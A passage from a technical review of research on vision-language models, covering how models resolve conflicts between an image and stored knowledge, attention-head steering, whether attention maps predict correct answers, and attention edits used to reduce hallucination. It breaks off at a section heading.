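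Even the 58% may overstate the problem. That figure is for InternVL2-8B and comes from comparing the scores of two colour words. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues report a visual accuracy of 83.6% for the same model in their steering experiment, before any intervention, on 293 of the images. A random subset is unlikely to differ that much, so the two figures were probably scored differently.

Their main finding comes from comparing hidden states for the blue banana with those for a normal one, at a depth before the photograph's colour scores higher than the remembered one. The two differed about as much when the model went on to answer "yellow" as when it answered "blue". A simple classifier could also read the colour from early layers about equally well in both cases. This is good evidence that the models usually register the colour and lose it later. They also report that the final gap between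 the two colours' scores predicts success across models, with a rank correlation of 0.85. That is close to true by definition, because they count a success whenever the gap favours the photograph.

The patching experiment by Nooralahzadeh and colleagues shows less than they claim. They copied hidden states from a run on an image of a normal yellow banana into a run on an image of a blue one. Replacing the states at every position switched 60–84% of answers to the usual colour, and in most models replacing only those at the image tokens did nearly as much. The answer therefore still depends on the image tokens at the patched depth. But the yellow banana's image tokens also indicate yellow, so the switch doesn't show that stored knowledge overruled the picture. Replacing only the state at the last position switched 0–1% of answers, although Lietzow and colleagues found large effects there.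 Depth may explain the difference, because patches at that position work mainly in the second half of the network and Nooralahzadeh and colleagues often patched earlier.

### Model, task or prompt

Part of the variation comes from the model. On the same images and the same kind of question, LLaVA-OneVision followed the photograph in 96% of cases and Qwen2-VL-7B in 75%. Larger models seem to follow it more often. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL also reached 96%, but both sizes of LLaVA-1.5 scored 91%. In Lietzow and colleagues' experiment, the larger Qwen and PaliGemma models were better at giving the usual colour when the question asked for it. Together, these results suggest that larger models are better at using whichever source the question names, rather than just relying more on one source. The evidence is thin, since it comes from a few model families and from different versions of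 Qwen.

The task also matters, but its effect varies between models. When Nooralahzadeh and colleagues switched from colour to size, BLIP-2 fell from 92% to 58%, but InternVL2-8B rose from 58% to 76%. The size results are doubtful, because the models showed the same preference only about half the time when asked which object was smaller instead of which was bigger. They may have been responding partly to keywords. In VLMBias, a benchmark of altered pictures of familiar things, models have to count features such as the legs on an animal with one too many, and they tend to give the usual number. Counting legs takes more careful inspection than naming a colour, so the visual evidence may be weaker, but a comparison across different pictures and models can't isolate that cause.

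Rewording a question without changing its meaning has a smaller effect. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues asked three models the colour question in eight phrasings. The preferred colour stayed the same in 94% of comparisons, and under all eight phrasings for 82% of the images. The models were inconsistent on the other 18%, where at least one rewording changed the preferred colour.

Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, give further reason to doubt that models generally default to one source. They tested conflicts between an image and a caption, such as a picture of a dog captioned "A photo of a cat", so both sources were in the input. They asked four models either what the image showed or what the caption said. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision did much worse on the caption questions, showing a bias towards the image.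 Qwen2.5-VL reported the image correctly in 91.7% of cases on Pascal VOC, a set of ordinary photographs, but in only 34.5% on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 by 32 pixels, so weak visual evidence may partly explain the gap.

The models that Lietzow and colleagues tested follow the image by default when everyday objects are recoloured. This default doesn't hold for every kind of conflict, and the same model can favour either the image or its stored knowledge depending on the pictures.

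### Raising some heads and lowering others

If a few attention heads determine which source the model follows, changing their strength should change the answer. Ortu, Jin and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Gemma3-12B in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025). They paired images from WHOOPS! with unfinished sentences. One picture shows a wolf howling at the sun, and its sentence is "The wolf is howling at the". Without the image, LLaVA-NeXT gives "moon" a probability of 78%. With the image, "moon" falls to 17% and "sun" becomes the most likely word at 26%.

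Ortu and colleagues applied the logit lens to each attention head's output. They picked the 20 heads that most favoured the commonsense word, which they call factual heads, and the 20 that most favoured the word matching the picture, which they call counterfactual heads. Most of these heads are in the final layers. In LLaVA-NeXT, the counterfactual heads place about 60% of their attention on the image, compared with just under 30% for the factual heads.

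The edit changes attention weights at the last position, after the softmax. A single number λ sets its strength:

- In counterfactual heads, multiply the weights on image tokens by (1 − λ).
- In factual heads, multiply the weights on text tokens by (1 + λ).

At λ = 1, the counterfactual heads copy nothing from the image and the factual heads copy twice as much as usual from the text. Ortu and colleagues raise λ as high as 3, which multiplies the counterfactual heads' attention weights on the image by −2. These heads then subtract twice what they would normally copy from the image. A softmax cannot produce negative weights, so at this strength the edit does more than redirect attention. Negative values of λ shift the balance in the opposite direction, towards the image.

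In LLaVA-NeXT, scaling the selected attention heads raised what the researchers call factual accuracy from 27% to 74%, while reversing the edit lowered it to 16%. In Gemma3, it rose from about 20% to a peak of 83%. As a control, the researchers applied the same scaling to 100 randomly chosen heads, a larger number than they had selected, and factual accuracy hardly changed. The effect therefore depends on which heads are scaled. The control would be stricter if the random heads came from the same late layers as the selected ones.

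"Factual accuracy" measures only the share of examples in which the commonsense word scores higher than the word that fits the picture, even if the model would write neither. As λ rose from 0 to 3 in LLaVA-NeXT, the commonsense word's average rank among all possible next words fell from 3rd to 31st. At λ = 3, "moon" may score higher than "sun" while a third word scores higher than both.

A "factual" completion can also be wrong here. Nothing in the sentence about the wolf calls for common knowledge, and someone describing the picture would finish it with "sun". If the sentences are read as descriptions, the edit that raised factual accuracy to 74% made most of them wrong.

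To check whether the models need the counterfactual heads for all visual questions, the researchers removed these heads' attention to the image and ran 1,000 questions from POPE, which asks whether an object is present in a clear photograph. Accuracy stayed at 87% in LLaVA-NeXT and 84% in Gemma3, while removing the whole image reduced it to chance. So the models can answer these questions without the counterfactual heads. But this test used λ = 1 on the counterfactual heads alone, so it doesn't show that POPE accuracy would hold under the full edit, which also amplifies the factual heads and uses λ = 3.

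The heads carry over reasonably well to other pictures. When Ortu and colleagues repeated the search on Visual-Counterfact, they found 13 of the same 20 counterfactual heads in LLaVA-NeXT and 14 of 20 in Gemma3, along with about half of the same factual heads.

### What a head edit can't decide

Hua and colleagues tested whether a single edit could improve answers to questions that called for different sources, which neither Lietzow and colleagues nor Ortu and colleagues did. They multiplied the output of single heads in Qwen2.5-VL by a constant, using 100 image–caption pairs from Pascal VOC to find heads worth changing. They then fixed the constant at 10 and tried three of these heads on five datasets. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the datasets.

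| Head multiplied by 10 | Pascal VOC: image / caption question | CIFAR-10: image / caption question | Bird colours: image / caption question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7 / 86.0 | 34.5 / 98.3 | 59.4 / 78.1 |
| Image head (layer 19, head 26) | 96.3 / 55.0 | 47.5 / 90.5 | 63.1 / 43.5 |
| Caption head (layer 13, head 26) | 73.5 / 96.3 | 24.8 / 99.3 | 40.3 / 95.6 |
| Router head (layer 11, head 14) | 95.2 / 92.3 | 44.5 / 98.1 | 60.8 / 73.2 |

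Amplifying the image head improved answers about the image (by 4.6 points on Pascal VOC) but worsened answers about the caption (by 31 points on the same dataset). Amplifying the caption head had the opposite effect. The edit applies the same multiplication whatever the user asks, so it can't select the source that the question calls for.

The router head is a partial exception. Amplifying it helped with both questions on Pascal VOC, apparently because its output depends on whether the question is about the image or the caption. On the bird pictures, however, it lowered accuracy on the caption question by 4.9 points. On CIFAR-10 it raised accuracy on the image question by about ten points, but the model still got more than half of those questions wrong. Amplifying a router head can strengthen a choice the model already makes, and it helps less where that choice is mostly wrong.

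Hua and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the models' hidden states for Pascal VOC. By the last layers, it classified almost perfectly whether the image and caption agreed. The hidden states therefore contain information about the conflict even when the models don't mention it in their answers. A gate could use this information to switch an edit on, but it would still need the question to choose the edit's direction.

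With Lietzow and colleagues' promoting heads removed, the model usually answers "blue" to both questions about the blue strawberry. Its answers become more consistent across the two wordings, but this is a fault because the change of wording matters here. A better reply to the second question might be "Usually red, though this one is blue." Lietzow, Ortu, Hua and their colleagues score only the next word, so their experiments can't show whether editing heads makes such a reply more or less likely.

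## Whether attention weights show what a model relies on

With the recoloured photographs, PaliGemma's heads attended to the picture under both questions but copied different information from it. This is one reason to doubt that a model attending to the right part of the image will answer correctly, which plans to stabilise a model by changing its attention usually assume. If the assumption is right, people can use an attention map to tell which answers to trust, and better attention alignment should produce better answers. Most direct tests of the assumption use clear images with one right answer.

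### Right place, wrong answer

*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared where models attend when they answer correctly and when they answer incorrectly. It used VisualCOT, a set of questions about images on which people have marked the region containing the evidence.

The measure divides the average attention per token in one part of the input by the average over the whole input. A value of 0.6 means tokens in that part receive, on average, 60% of the overall average. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, image tokens receive less attention than text tokens at every depth, but their share grows in the later layers. The first layer spreads its attention almost evenly over the image, and layers 6 to 11 give the image little attention. Layers 16 to 26 concentrate on a few patches, mostly where the evidence is.

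These deep layers favoured the marked region over the rest of the picture even when the answer was wrong, and the pattern appeared in several model families. In one example, the model attended to the evidence but associated the word "logitech" with "nano receiver", probably because the two often occur together in its training data. Attending to the evidence is therefore not enough for a correct answer, although some wrong answers may still come from attending to the wrong region, since the comparison uses averages over many questions.

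Liu and colleagues then used the attention map to highlight the evidence in the image. With about 100 annotated examples, they found the 10% of layers whose attention best separated evidence patches from other patches. For each new question, they averaged the attention of those layers, replaced the score of any patch that scored more than ten times as high as every neighbour, and blurred the result into a mask. They laid the mask over the image, and the model answered from the highlighted version. They report that this improved accuracy in models from the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families without further training.

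The method changes the input without changing the attention weights. Its success suggests that deep-layer attention can locate evidence that the model fails to use, but it does not suggest that raising the same weights would help. On a duck-rabbit drawing, the mask would highlight whatever the model already attends to, which could strengthen its default reading.

### Does sharp attention predict a correct answer?

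People who inspect attention maps often trust an answer more when the map shows one bright spot than when it shows a scatter. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, tested this on LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. They averaged each layer's attention over its heads and over the words of the answer, which gives every patch s a share mₛ of the attention, and computed the entropy

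H = −Σ mₛ log mₛ

Entropy is zero if one patch receives all the attention and highest if every patch receives the same share. Another measure was the number of separate clusters that the most attended patches formed.

Over 3,090 questions, the correlation with correctness was −0.012 for entropy and 0.001 for the number of attention clusters, and neither differed detectably from zero. When asked "Is the dog wearing a collar?" about a dog with a collar, PaliGemma concentrated its attention in a single cluster and answered "No".

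Hiding the 30% of image patches that received the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma, so both models rely on those patches. But the shape of the attention map doesn't show whether the model will interpret them correctly.

Mann and colleagues compared sharpness with other predictors on 1,000 adversarial POPE questions. The table gives each predictor's AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

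| Predictor | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness of attention | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Probability the model gives its answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |
| Linear classifier on one layer's hidden state | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

The agreement measure, self-consistency, is the share of ten randomly sampled answers that match the most common one. When all ten agreed, the answer was correct 90.8% of the time, but sampling ten answers takes ten times as much computation as sampling one. The linear classifier needs only one run, but training it requires answers labelled right or wrong.

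The classifier's lead is smaller outside POPE. Across four benchmarks and three models, it beat the model's own confidence in only 7 of 12 comparisons. On VQAv2, a benchmark of general questions about photographs, PaliGemma's confidence scored 0.892 and the classifier 0.795. Attention is still somewhat informative, since a classifier trained on the attention of all 32 LLaVA layers reached 0.725. Sharpness doesn't measure whether attention is concentrated on the right object, so these results are stronger evidence against trusting concentrated attention than against alignment itself.

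A classifier can also predict from a hidden state whether an answer is correct, even if the model doesn't depend on the part of the state that the classifier uses. In LLaVA, zeroing the five neurons that mattered most to a sparse version of the classifier lowered accuracy on 200 questions from 54.5% to 52.5%, a difference of four answers. Zeroing five random neurons did not change accuracy. In Qwen2-VL, zeroing the ten most important neurons had no effect.

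These tests used questions with one right answer. On a bistable image, a model that always names the same animal would get the highest self-consistency score.

### Patches that attract attention and carry little

Attention maps also mislead because some image tokens draw attention no matter what the model is writing about. These tokens, called visual attention sinks, usually lie in the background and contribute very little to the output. *Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar group, called inert tokens, which it identifies partly by their content.

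They apply the logit lens to each image token at every layer. A token covering a phone decodes into nonsense in the early layers and into "phone" after about layer 20. An inert token decodes into the same unrelated word, such as "kwiet" in LLaVA-1.5-7B, through most of the network. When that model wrote "phone", some of the patches it attended to most were background patches that decoded into "kwiet".

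To find inert tokens automatically, Chen and colleagues first list the words that dominate the decodings of many highly attended tokens. They then mark a token as inert if those words account for a large enough share of its decodings across the layers. A head's Non-Hijacked Visual Attention Ratio (NHAR) is the attention it gives to the remaining image tokens:

NHAR = Σ Aᵥ, over image tokens v that are not inert

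Suppose one head puts 60% of its attention on the image, but 45 percentage points of that go to inert tokens. Its NHAR is 0.15. Another head puts 30% on the image, with 5 points on inert tokens, so its NHAR is 0.25. The second head ranks higher by NHAR, even though the first puts more total attention on the image. Chen and colleagues average the score over words that name real objects in captions of 500 photographs and keep the top 450 heads, nearly half of the 1,024 in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

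They compared the two rankings by strengthening the selected heads' attention to the image while the model wrote captions. Without this change, 48.2% of captions named an absent object (CHAIRs). Strengthening the heads with the most total image attention reduced this to 7.8%, and strengthening those with the highest NHAR reduced it to 18.2%. However, ranking by total image attention avoided errors largely by making the model name fewer objects. The F1 score, which falls if a caption omits real objects or adds false ones, dropped from 76.4 to 65.8 with that ranking but rose slightly to 76.7 with NHAR.

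Attention to inert tokens was higher for words naming hallucinated objects, but that attention may not cause the hallucinations. When Chen and colleagues also suppressed attention to inert tokens, CHAIRs rose slightly, to between 19.0% and 20.2%. These results all come from clear photographs.

### Heads that follow the description

A more demanding way to select heads is to check whether their attention moves when the question changes. Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, did this with comic strips of six panels. They asked Qwen3-VL-8B about each panel in turn and recorded how much attention every head sent to each panel from the last token of the prompt. The score of a head is

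Gaze score = (1/6) Σₖ Aₖₖ

where Aₖₖ is the attention on panel k when the question is about panel k, averaged over 500 strips. The 100 highest-scoring heads out of 1,152 are the gaze heads. When the model describes a whole strip unprompted by such questions, their attention moves from panel to panel in step with the text.

To test whether these heads also influence the text, Gandikota and Bau forced their attention onto one panel by adding a very large number to the attention logits of that panel's tokens and subtracting it from those of the other panels. When asked about the main action in the strip, the model then described the chosen panel in 83.1% of cases, as judged by a language model, compared with 16.7% expected by chance. When they applied the same edit to random heads, the model described the chosen panel in 14.6% of cases. When they applied it to all heads at once, the rate was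 0.9% and the output was junk.

In one test, the researchers asked the model "What is happening in this panel of the comic strip?" without saying which panel. The model normally described the first panel or the whole strip. When they fixed its gaze heads on one panel, it described that panel 79.4% of the time. The edit resolved the ambiguity, but the researchers had chosen the panel, so the result doesn't help a model work out what a user means.

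The edit also worked on ordinary photographs, where the model named the object in the chosen region in 76.5% of cases, against 25.9% with other heads. It worked poorly in some other models, reaching 39.0% in LLaVA-1.5-13B and 8.3% in Bunny-3B. Gandikota and Bau suggest that gaze heads may form only when developers train the vision encoder together with the language model, but they have not tested this in a controlled comparison.

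### Steerability and necessity

Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, re-examined such claims by separating two properties. A set of heads is steerable if forcing its attention onto a region moves the answer towards that region, and necessary if the answer gets worse when the heads can't attend to the image. A model might have heads that can redirect its answers but that it doesn't normally rely on.

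They also asked how much the result depends on the way researchers look for heads. Each of their searches ranks heads by their attention to a target region, and they varied three choices:

- The question names a position ("What is happening in the N-th panel from the left?") or an object ("Find the truck.").
- The attention comes from the last prompt token, the question tokens or the generated answer tokens.
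- The images are strips of comic panels or strips of photographs.

This gives twelve searches, one of which is the gaze-head method, which combines a position question, the last token and comics. Two searches on different halves of the same data shared 96 to 99 of their top 100 heads. Changing the images left a median of 84 in common, changing the question left 55, and changing the tokens that supply the attention left 49. About half of the heads found to attend to the right region therefore change with where in the text one measures.

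For steerability, Kadir and Sonntag showed Qwen3-VL-8B four photographs in a 2 × 2 grid with four lettered answers. They steered a head set S once towards the photograph for the correct letter c and once towards the photograph for another letter d. The Contrastive Evidence-Region Steering score is

CERS = average of [P(c | S → c) − P(c | S → d)]

If the correct letter has a probability of 0.7 with attention on its own photograph and 0.4 with attention on the other, the item contributes 0.3. Both probabilities are measured with the same picture and heads, so the model's general preference for a letter cancels out.

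For necessity, they blocked the heads' attention to the image while the model answered a four-way question about one photograph. They repeated this with a photograph that showed none of the four options. The Necessity Contrast Score subtracts the two losses:

NCS = (drop in P(c), matching photograph) − (drop in P(c), unrelated photograph)

In a repeat run with one of the strongest sets, the probability of the correct letter fell from 0.995 to 0.883 on matching photographs and rose from 0.217 to 0.230 on unrelated ones. Adding the fall and the rise gives the set an NCS of 0.112 + 0.013 = 0.125.

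Each discovered set of heads was compared with 20 layer-matched random sets, which contain the same number of heads from each layer but none of the discovered ones. These controls matter because heads in the same layer may have similar effects whatever they attend to. The table shows the six searches that used photographs and how many random sets each discovered set outperformed.

| Question and source of attention | CERS | Mean CERS of random sets | Random sets beaten on CERS | NCS | Random sets beaten on NCS |
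|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position, last token | 0.159 | 0.092 | 13 of 20 | −0.002 | 3 of 20 |
| Position, answer tokens | 0.073 | 0.025 | 12 of 20 | 0.038 | 20 of 20 |
| Position, question tokens | 0.169 | −0.056 | 16 of 20 | 0.036 | 20 of 20 |
| Object, last token | −0.132 | 0.257 | 4 of 20 | −0.002 | 5 of 20 |
| Object, answer tokens | 0.102 | 0.084 | 12 of 20 | 0.010 | 19 of 20 |
| Object, question tokens | 0.148 | 0.147 | 12 of 20 | 0.126 | 20 of 20 |

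No discovered set of heads steered better than all the random sets it was compared with, on photographs or on comics. Individual random sets scored from −0.34 to +0.84. Kadir and Sonntag say the original gaze-head comparison used one random draw, which can't show where a result falls in so wide a range. However, Gandikota and Bau found that random heads failed to redirect the answer at every set size they tried.

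The necessity results were much clearer. The two sets found with object questions and question tokens also scored higher than all 250 random sets in a larger comparison, by 17 to 19 standard deviations. Only these two remain significant after correction for testing twelve sets. The 100 heads with the most image attention had an NCS of −0.002, so high image attention doesn't make heads necessary. Sets chosen to cause general damage, such as whole layers or 400 random heads, scored at most 0.025.

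Those heads are necessary only to a degree, since the model still gave the correct letter a probability of 0.88 without them. Blocking attention at the question and option tokens produced the entire effect, and blocking it only at the last token changed nothing. The model seems to extract the relevant image information while processing the question, which would explain why heads found from the last token aren't needed for this task.

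In one follow-up, Kadir and Sonntag asked "Which of the following is shown in this image?" about 120 grids, and all four options were correct because each named a photograph in the grid. Without steering, the target photograph's letter had a probability of 0.23, close to an even split. Again, no discovered set steered better than the best of its 100 random sets. This test is the closest to referential ambiguity, and it does not support choosing heads by attention to push a model towards one of several valid answers with an edit this strong.

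### How far the negative result reaches

The strength of the edit may account for much of the steering result. Kadir and Sonntag followed the released gaze-head code and added 10,000 to the attention logits of the chosen region. After the softmax, this puts all of a head's attention on that region, even if the head normally attends only to text, so the choice of heads may hardly matter.

A small pilot supports this explanation. With a change of 3 instead of 10,000, the two most necessary sets of heads scored 0.869 and 0.789 on CERS, far above the means of their random sets (−0.103 and 0.204). A change of 3 is still large, because adding it to one region and subtracting it from the others multiplies the ratio between their attention weights by about 400. The pilot compared each discovered set with only five random ones, so a set with no special effect would score highest one time in six. The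 effect of gentler steering could depend on choosing the right heads, but the pilot is too small to establish this.

Only Qwen3-VL-8B was tested with all twelve searches. Heads found from question tokens on object questions were also necessary in Qwen3-VL-4B (0.054) and Qwen2-VL-7B (0.029), but less so. In five models on other benchmarks, every set of heads found from question or answer tokens had a higher NCS than its random set, but each was compared with only one random set. Heads found from the last token were also clearly necessary in one of the five, Qwen3.5-9B, so question tokens don't have an advantage in every model.

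These results do not refute the comic-strip experiment either, because choosing a letter requires one output token, while describing a panel may require the model to return to the image as it writes. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) supports a narrower role for gaze heads. It identified groups of heads that perform different steps of a task and compared them with the published gaze-head ranking. The top 100 gaze heads included 23 of the 32 heads that read the chosen item from the image, but none of the 16 heads in the language group. Gaze heads may matter for reading out a region the model has already selected, but much less for selecting it.

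### Does attention resemble human gaze?

Attention maps can also be judged by how well they match where people look. For *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 49 people viewing 200 photographs. One group described the scene, and the other described what a person in the picture was paying attention to. The researchers trained four small captioning models on the same data, one for each pairing of two kinds of image encoder with two kinds of text decoder, and correlated the models' attention maps with the gaze maps.

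Models with an LSTM decoder, an older design that processes words one at a time, reached 81–89% of the agreement between two people, compared with 47–74% for models with a transformer decoder, the type used in current language models. Two people's maps correlate at only about 0.25, so even 89% of that agreement is a weak correlation.

The more human-like maps also changed less between tasks. The LSTM models' maps for the two tasks correlated at 0.75 and 0.77, compared with 0.66 for people and about 0.35 for the transformer models. Much of their similarity to human maps could therefore come from attention to places that are usually interesting, whatever the question.

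Large vision-language models can adapt their predictions of where people look to the viewer's task, without training on gaze. Zhang (2026), in *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking and Gemma-4-26B to predict where people would look in 4,887 scenes while searching for an object or viewing freely. The models' predictions matched human fixations better when the model and the viewer had the same goal, even in scenes without the object. This is evidence that the models represent which places matter for a goal.

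Both comparisons measure only how similar the maps are, so they don't test whether a model needs the regions it attends to or uses them correctly. Both also used ordinary scenes. People look at different parts of a duck-rabbit drawing depending on which animal they see, so human gaze would not provide a single target to imitate there.

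## Changing attention weights while the model runs

If a model writes "fork" because the preceding words make a fork likely, giving the image more attention at that step might prevent the mistake. Several methods do this by changing attention logits or weights at each step, without further training. Their changes are much smaller than the 10,000 that Gandikota and Bau added to hold a model's attention on one comic panel. Tests of these methods used clear images and mostly measured hallucination, so their effect on an image with two readings mostly has to be inferred, partly from the arithmetic of the softmax.

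### What a boost does to two competing regions

The simplest edit adds the same number b to the logit of every image token j before the softmax:

s′ⱼ = sⱼ + b

This multiplies the token's attention weight, relative to any unedited token, by eᵇ. Adding ln 3 (about 1.1) therefore triples it.

Suppose one attention head, at the position where the model is about to answer, can attend to four tokens. Region A of a duck-rabbit drawing supports the duck and has a logit of 1.0. Region B supports the rabbit and has a logit of 0.8. A word in the question has a logit of 2.0, and a sink, which attracts attention whatever the model is writing, has a logit of 3.0. The table shows the attention weights under different edits.

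| Edit | Region A | Region B | Question word | Sink | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 6.9% | 22.8% | 62.0% | 1.22 |
| Add ln 3 to both regions | 19.3% | 15.8% | 17.5% | 47.5% | 1.22 |
| Multiply both regions' logits by 1.5 | 12.7% | 9.4% | 20.9% | 56.9% | 1.35 |
| Add ln 3 to region B only | 7.4% | 18.1% | 20.0% | 54.5% | 0.41 |

Adding ln 3 to the attention scores of both regions raises the image's total share of attention from about 15% to 35%, but leaves the ratio between the regions at 1.22 to 1. Within this head, a uniform boost therefore doesn't resolve the ambiguity between the readings.

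It could still strengthen the model's default. The gap between the regions' attention weights grows from 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points, and the final softmax over words depends on differences between scores. If each region adds to its animal's score in proportion to its attention weight, the duck's lead from this head more than doubles. The question word also gets less weight, which might make the answer less sensitive to wording.

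Scaling up the logits widens the gap between the regions, so it favours the region that already had the higher logit. Boosting only region B reverses the order, but someone must first decide that they want the rabbit reading.

### The original method

Liu, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Paying More Attention to Image*, developed PAI, which later papers often use for comparison. They had noticed that a model that invents an object in a caption often invents it again when it receives only the preceding words and no image. PAI tries to counter this by changing the logits from the last position n to every image token j:

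s′ₙⱼ = sₙⱼ + α·|sₙⱼ|

It applies this to every head for each new word, but skips the shallow layers, where the start-of-text token has not yet become an attention sink. The strength α is 0.5 for LLaVA-1.5, 0.6 for Shikra and 0.2 for MiniGPT-4, which has only 32 image tokens.

PAI can widen or narrow the differences in attention between regions, depending on the sign of their logits. With α = 0.5, a positive logit grows by half, as in the third row of the table. A negative logit is halved, so −1.0 and −1.2 become −0.5 and −0.6, and the ratio between the two regions' attention weights falls from 1.22 to 1.11. The sign does not matter in the unedited model, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the attention weights unchanged.

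PAI also includes contrastive decoding, which lowers the probability of words that the model would favour without the image:

p = γ·p(with image) − (γ − 1)·p(without image)

With γ = 1.1, a word with a probability of 0.30 with the image and 0.50 without it gets 0.33 − 0.05 = 0.28.

When the models always picked the most probable next word, PAI reduced the share of captions that named an object not in the image (CHAIRs) from 46.6% to 24.8% in LLaVA-1.5, from 51.2% to 37.6% in Shikra and from 32.8% to 26.3% in MiniGPT-4. On POPE, LLaVA's accuracy rose by only about one point.

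The strength, α, has to be tuned carefully. In LLaVA, CHAIRs fell from 42.4% at α = 0.4 to 24.6% at 0.5 and 7.8% at 0.6, but at 0.6 the captions also left out many real objects. Liu and colleagues stopped the experiment at 0.7 because the responses had become unbalanced.

### Rebalancing text and image in selected heads

PAI edits all heads in the layers it changes. In *Mitigating Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) first looked for the heads that contribute most to invented objects. They removed each head in LLaVA-1.5-7B and measured how much this lowered the probability of hallucinated words compared with other words. In the 20 heads most closely tied to hallucination, text received 5.1 times as much attention as the image, compared with 2.4 times in the average head and 1.5 times in the 20 heads least involved. The most involved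 heads were mainly in the middle and upper layers.

AIR edits only those 20 heads, and only when a head's attention to text exceeds 0.3. After the softmax, it multiplies the weights on text tokens by 0.1 and those on image tokens by 3.5. If the question word and the sink in the example both count as text, the image's weight rises from 15% to 53% and the text's falls from 85% to 8%. The weights no longer add up to one, but the ratio between the two regions stays at 1.22. The image's weight relative to text increases by a factor of 35, so this edit is much stronger than adding ln 3.

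The trigger may do very little, because the formula as written adds up the attention that all text positions give to text. Any text position before the image can attend only to text, so each adds 1 to the sum. The total would then always exceed 0.3, unless the code averages it.

AIR also evens out the attention weights, partly by mixing each one 70:30 with the average weight. This narrows the gap between the weights of competing regions, which a uniform boost can't do. On its own, this step lowered LLaVA's CHAIRs only from 51.8% to 48.6%. The rebalancing alone lowered it to 32.1%, and both steps together lowered it to 28.8%. With both steps, CHAIRs also fell from 43.0% to 21.3% in MiniGPT-4, from 54.7% to 30.1% in InstructBLIP and from 55.4% to 30.3% in Shikra, while LLaVA's score on MM-Vet, a test of general ability, rose from 27.6 to 32.0.

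Models can give too much attention to the image as well as to text. *Modality Bias in LVLMs* (2025) links hallucinations to two patterns, one dominated by text and one by the image. An edit that always shifts attention towards the image could make the image-dominated pattern worse.

### Editing only at certain words

Words such as "the" and "of" seldom depend on the image. Lei, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *See Only When Needed*, therefore change attention only when the model seems uncertain about the next word. Their method, CAI, applies the logit lens to the previous layer's hidden state and computes the entropy of the result. If the entropy exceeds a threshold and the layer is late enough, CAI changes the logits of the image tokens:

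s′ⱼ = sⱼ + wⱼ·|sⱼ|

The weight wⱼ depends on the similarity between image token j and the last position's hidden state at the bottom of the network. On one part of POPE, the best settings for LLaVA-1.5 were a starting layer of 27 out of 32 and an entropy threshold of 0.1. This threshold is so low that, with only two candidate words, the edit would begin once the leading word's probability fell below about 98%. On MME, a benchmark of yes/no questions, CAI edited between 7% and 39% of the generated tokens, depending on the layer.

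CAI is meant to select relevant regions as well as uncertain words, but it only mildly favours some regions over others. Lei and colleagues pass the cosine similarity, which lies between −1 and 1, through a sigmoid function, so every image token is boosted, with a weight wⱼ between 0.27 and 0.73. PAI's α of 0.5 is in the middle of that range. The hidden state at the bottom of the network also mostly reflects the word just written, not the next one. After "I see a", CAI would give the largest boost to regions similar to "a". The timing of the edit may therefore matter more than the choice of regions, but Lei and colleagues didn't test the two separately.

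The CAI paper proves that adding a multiple of the similarity to each logit is the smallest change in attention that achieves a given shift towards similar regions. However, CAI also multiplies the similarity by the size of the logit, so the proof doesn't cover the rule CAI uses.

Like PAI, CAI can include contrastive decoding. The attention edit alone lowered LLaVA's CHAIRs from 56.6% to 43.6%, and adding contrastive decoding lowered it to 39.6%. On the POPE questions in the same comparison, the attention edit raised accuracy from 74.8% to 77.1%, and adding contrastive decoding raised it to 83.7%. The attention edit therefore produced most of the improvement in captions, while contrastive decoding produced most of the improvement on yes/no questions. In InstructBLIP, the full method lowered CHAIRs only from 54.2% to 52.8%.

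An uncertainty trigger misses confident mistakes. In one example, the model reported a nonexistent plane with so little uncertainty that CAI never intervened. The same would happen with a duck-rabbit drawing that the model confidently calls a duck. If the drawing were close to the angle where the model switches between duck and rabbit, the entropy would probably be high enough to trigger the edit. CAI would then boost the influence of the whole image, including the evidence for both animals.

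Bu, Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Conscious Gaze*, use a trigger that measures whether the next word depends on combining the image with the text. For each of the 40 to 60 most probable next words y, they compute the logit ℓ with both inputs, with each input alone and with neither:

I(y) = ℓ(image and text) − ℓ(image) − ℓ(text) + ℓ(neither)

Suppose "dog" has logits of 8, 4, 3 and 2 in these four cases, and "cat" has 5, 4, 3 and 2. Then I is 3 for "dog" and 0 for "cat". The variance is 2.25, which is above the threshold of 1.8 that Bu and colleagues use for InstructBLIP, so the edit begins. At the last position, it adds half the average absolute attention logit across all heads to each image token's attention logit. Each image token's logit therefore rises by the same amount in every head in the layer. In InstructBLIP, editing layers 4 to 8 worked better than editing earlier or later ones.

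This trigger doesn't detect ambiguity either. If the image and the text jointly support "duck" and "rabbit" equally, both words have the same value of I. The edit may still begin because other candidates, such as "the", have much lower values, but the trigger doesn't indicate that both animals fit the input.

When the models sampled words at random, the edit raised F1 scores on POPE from 80.3 to 83.7 for InstructBLIP, from 79.5 to 86.2 for LLaVA-1.5, from 81.6 to 86.8 for Qwen-VL and from 80.2 to 82.5 for mPLUG-Owl2. These gains depend heavily on the baseline. Beam search alone raised LLaVA's score to 85.0, and the edit then added only 1.1 points.

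### Reducing the influence of text within a head

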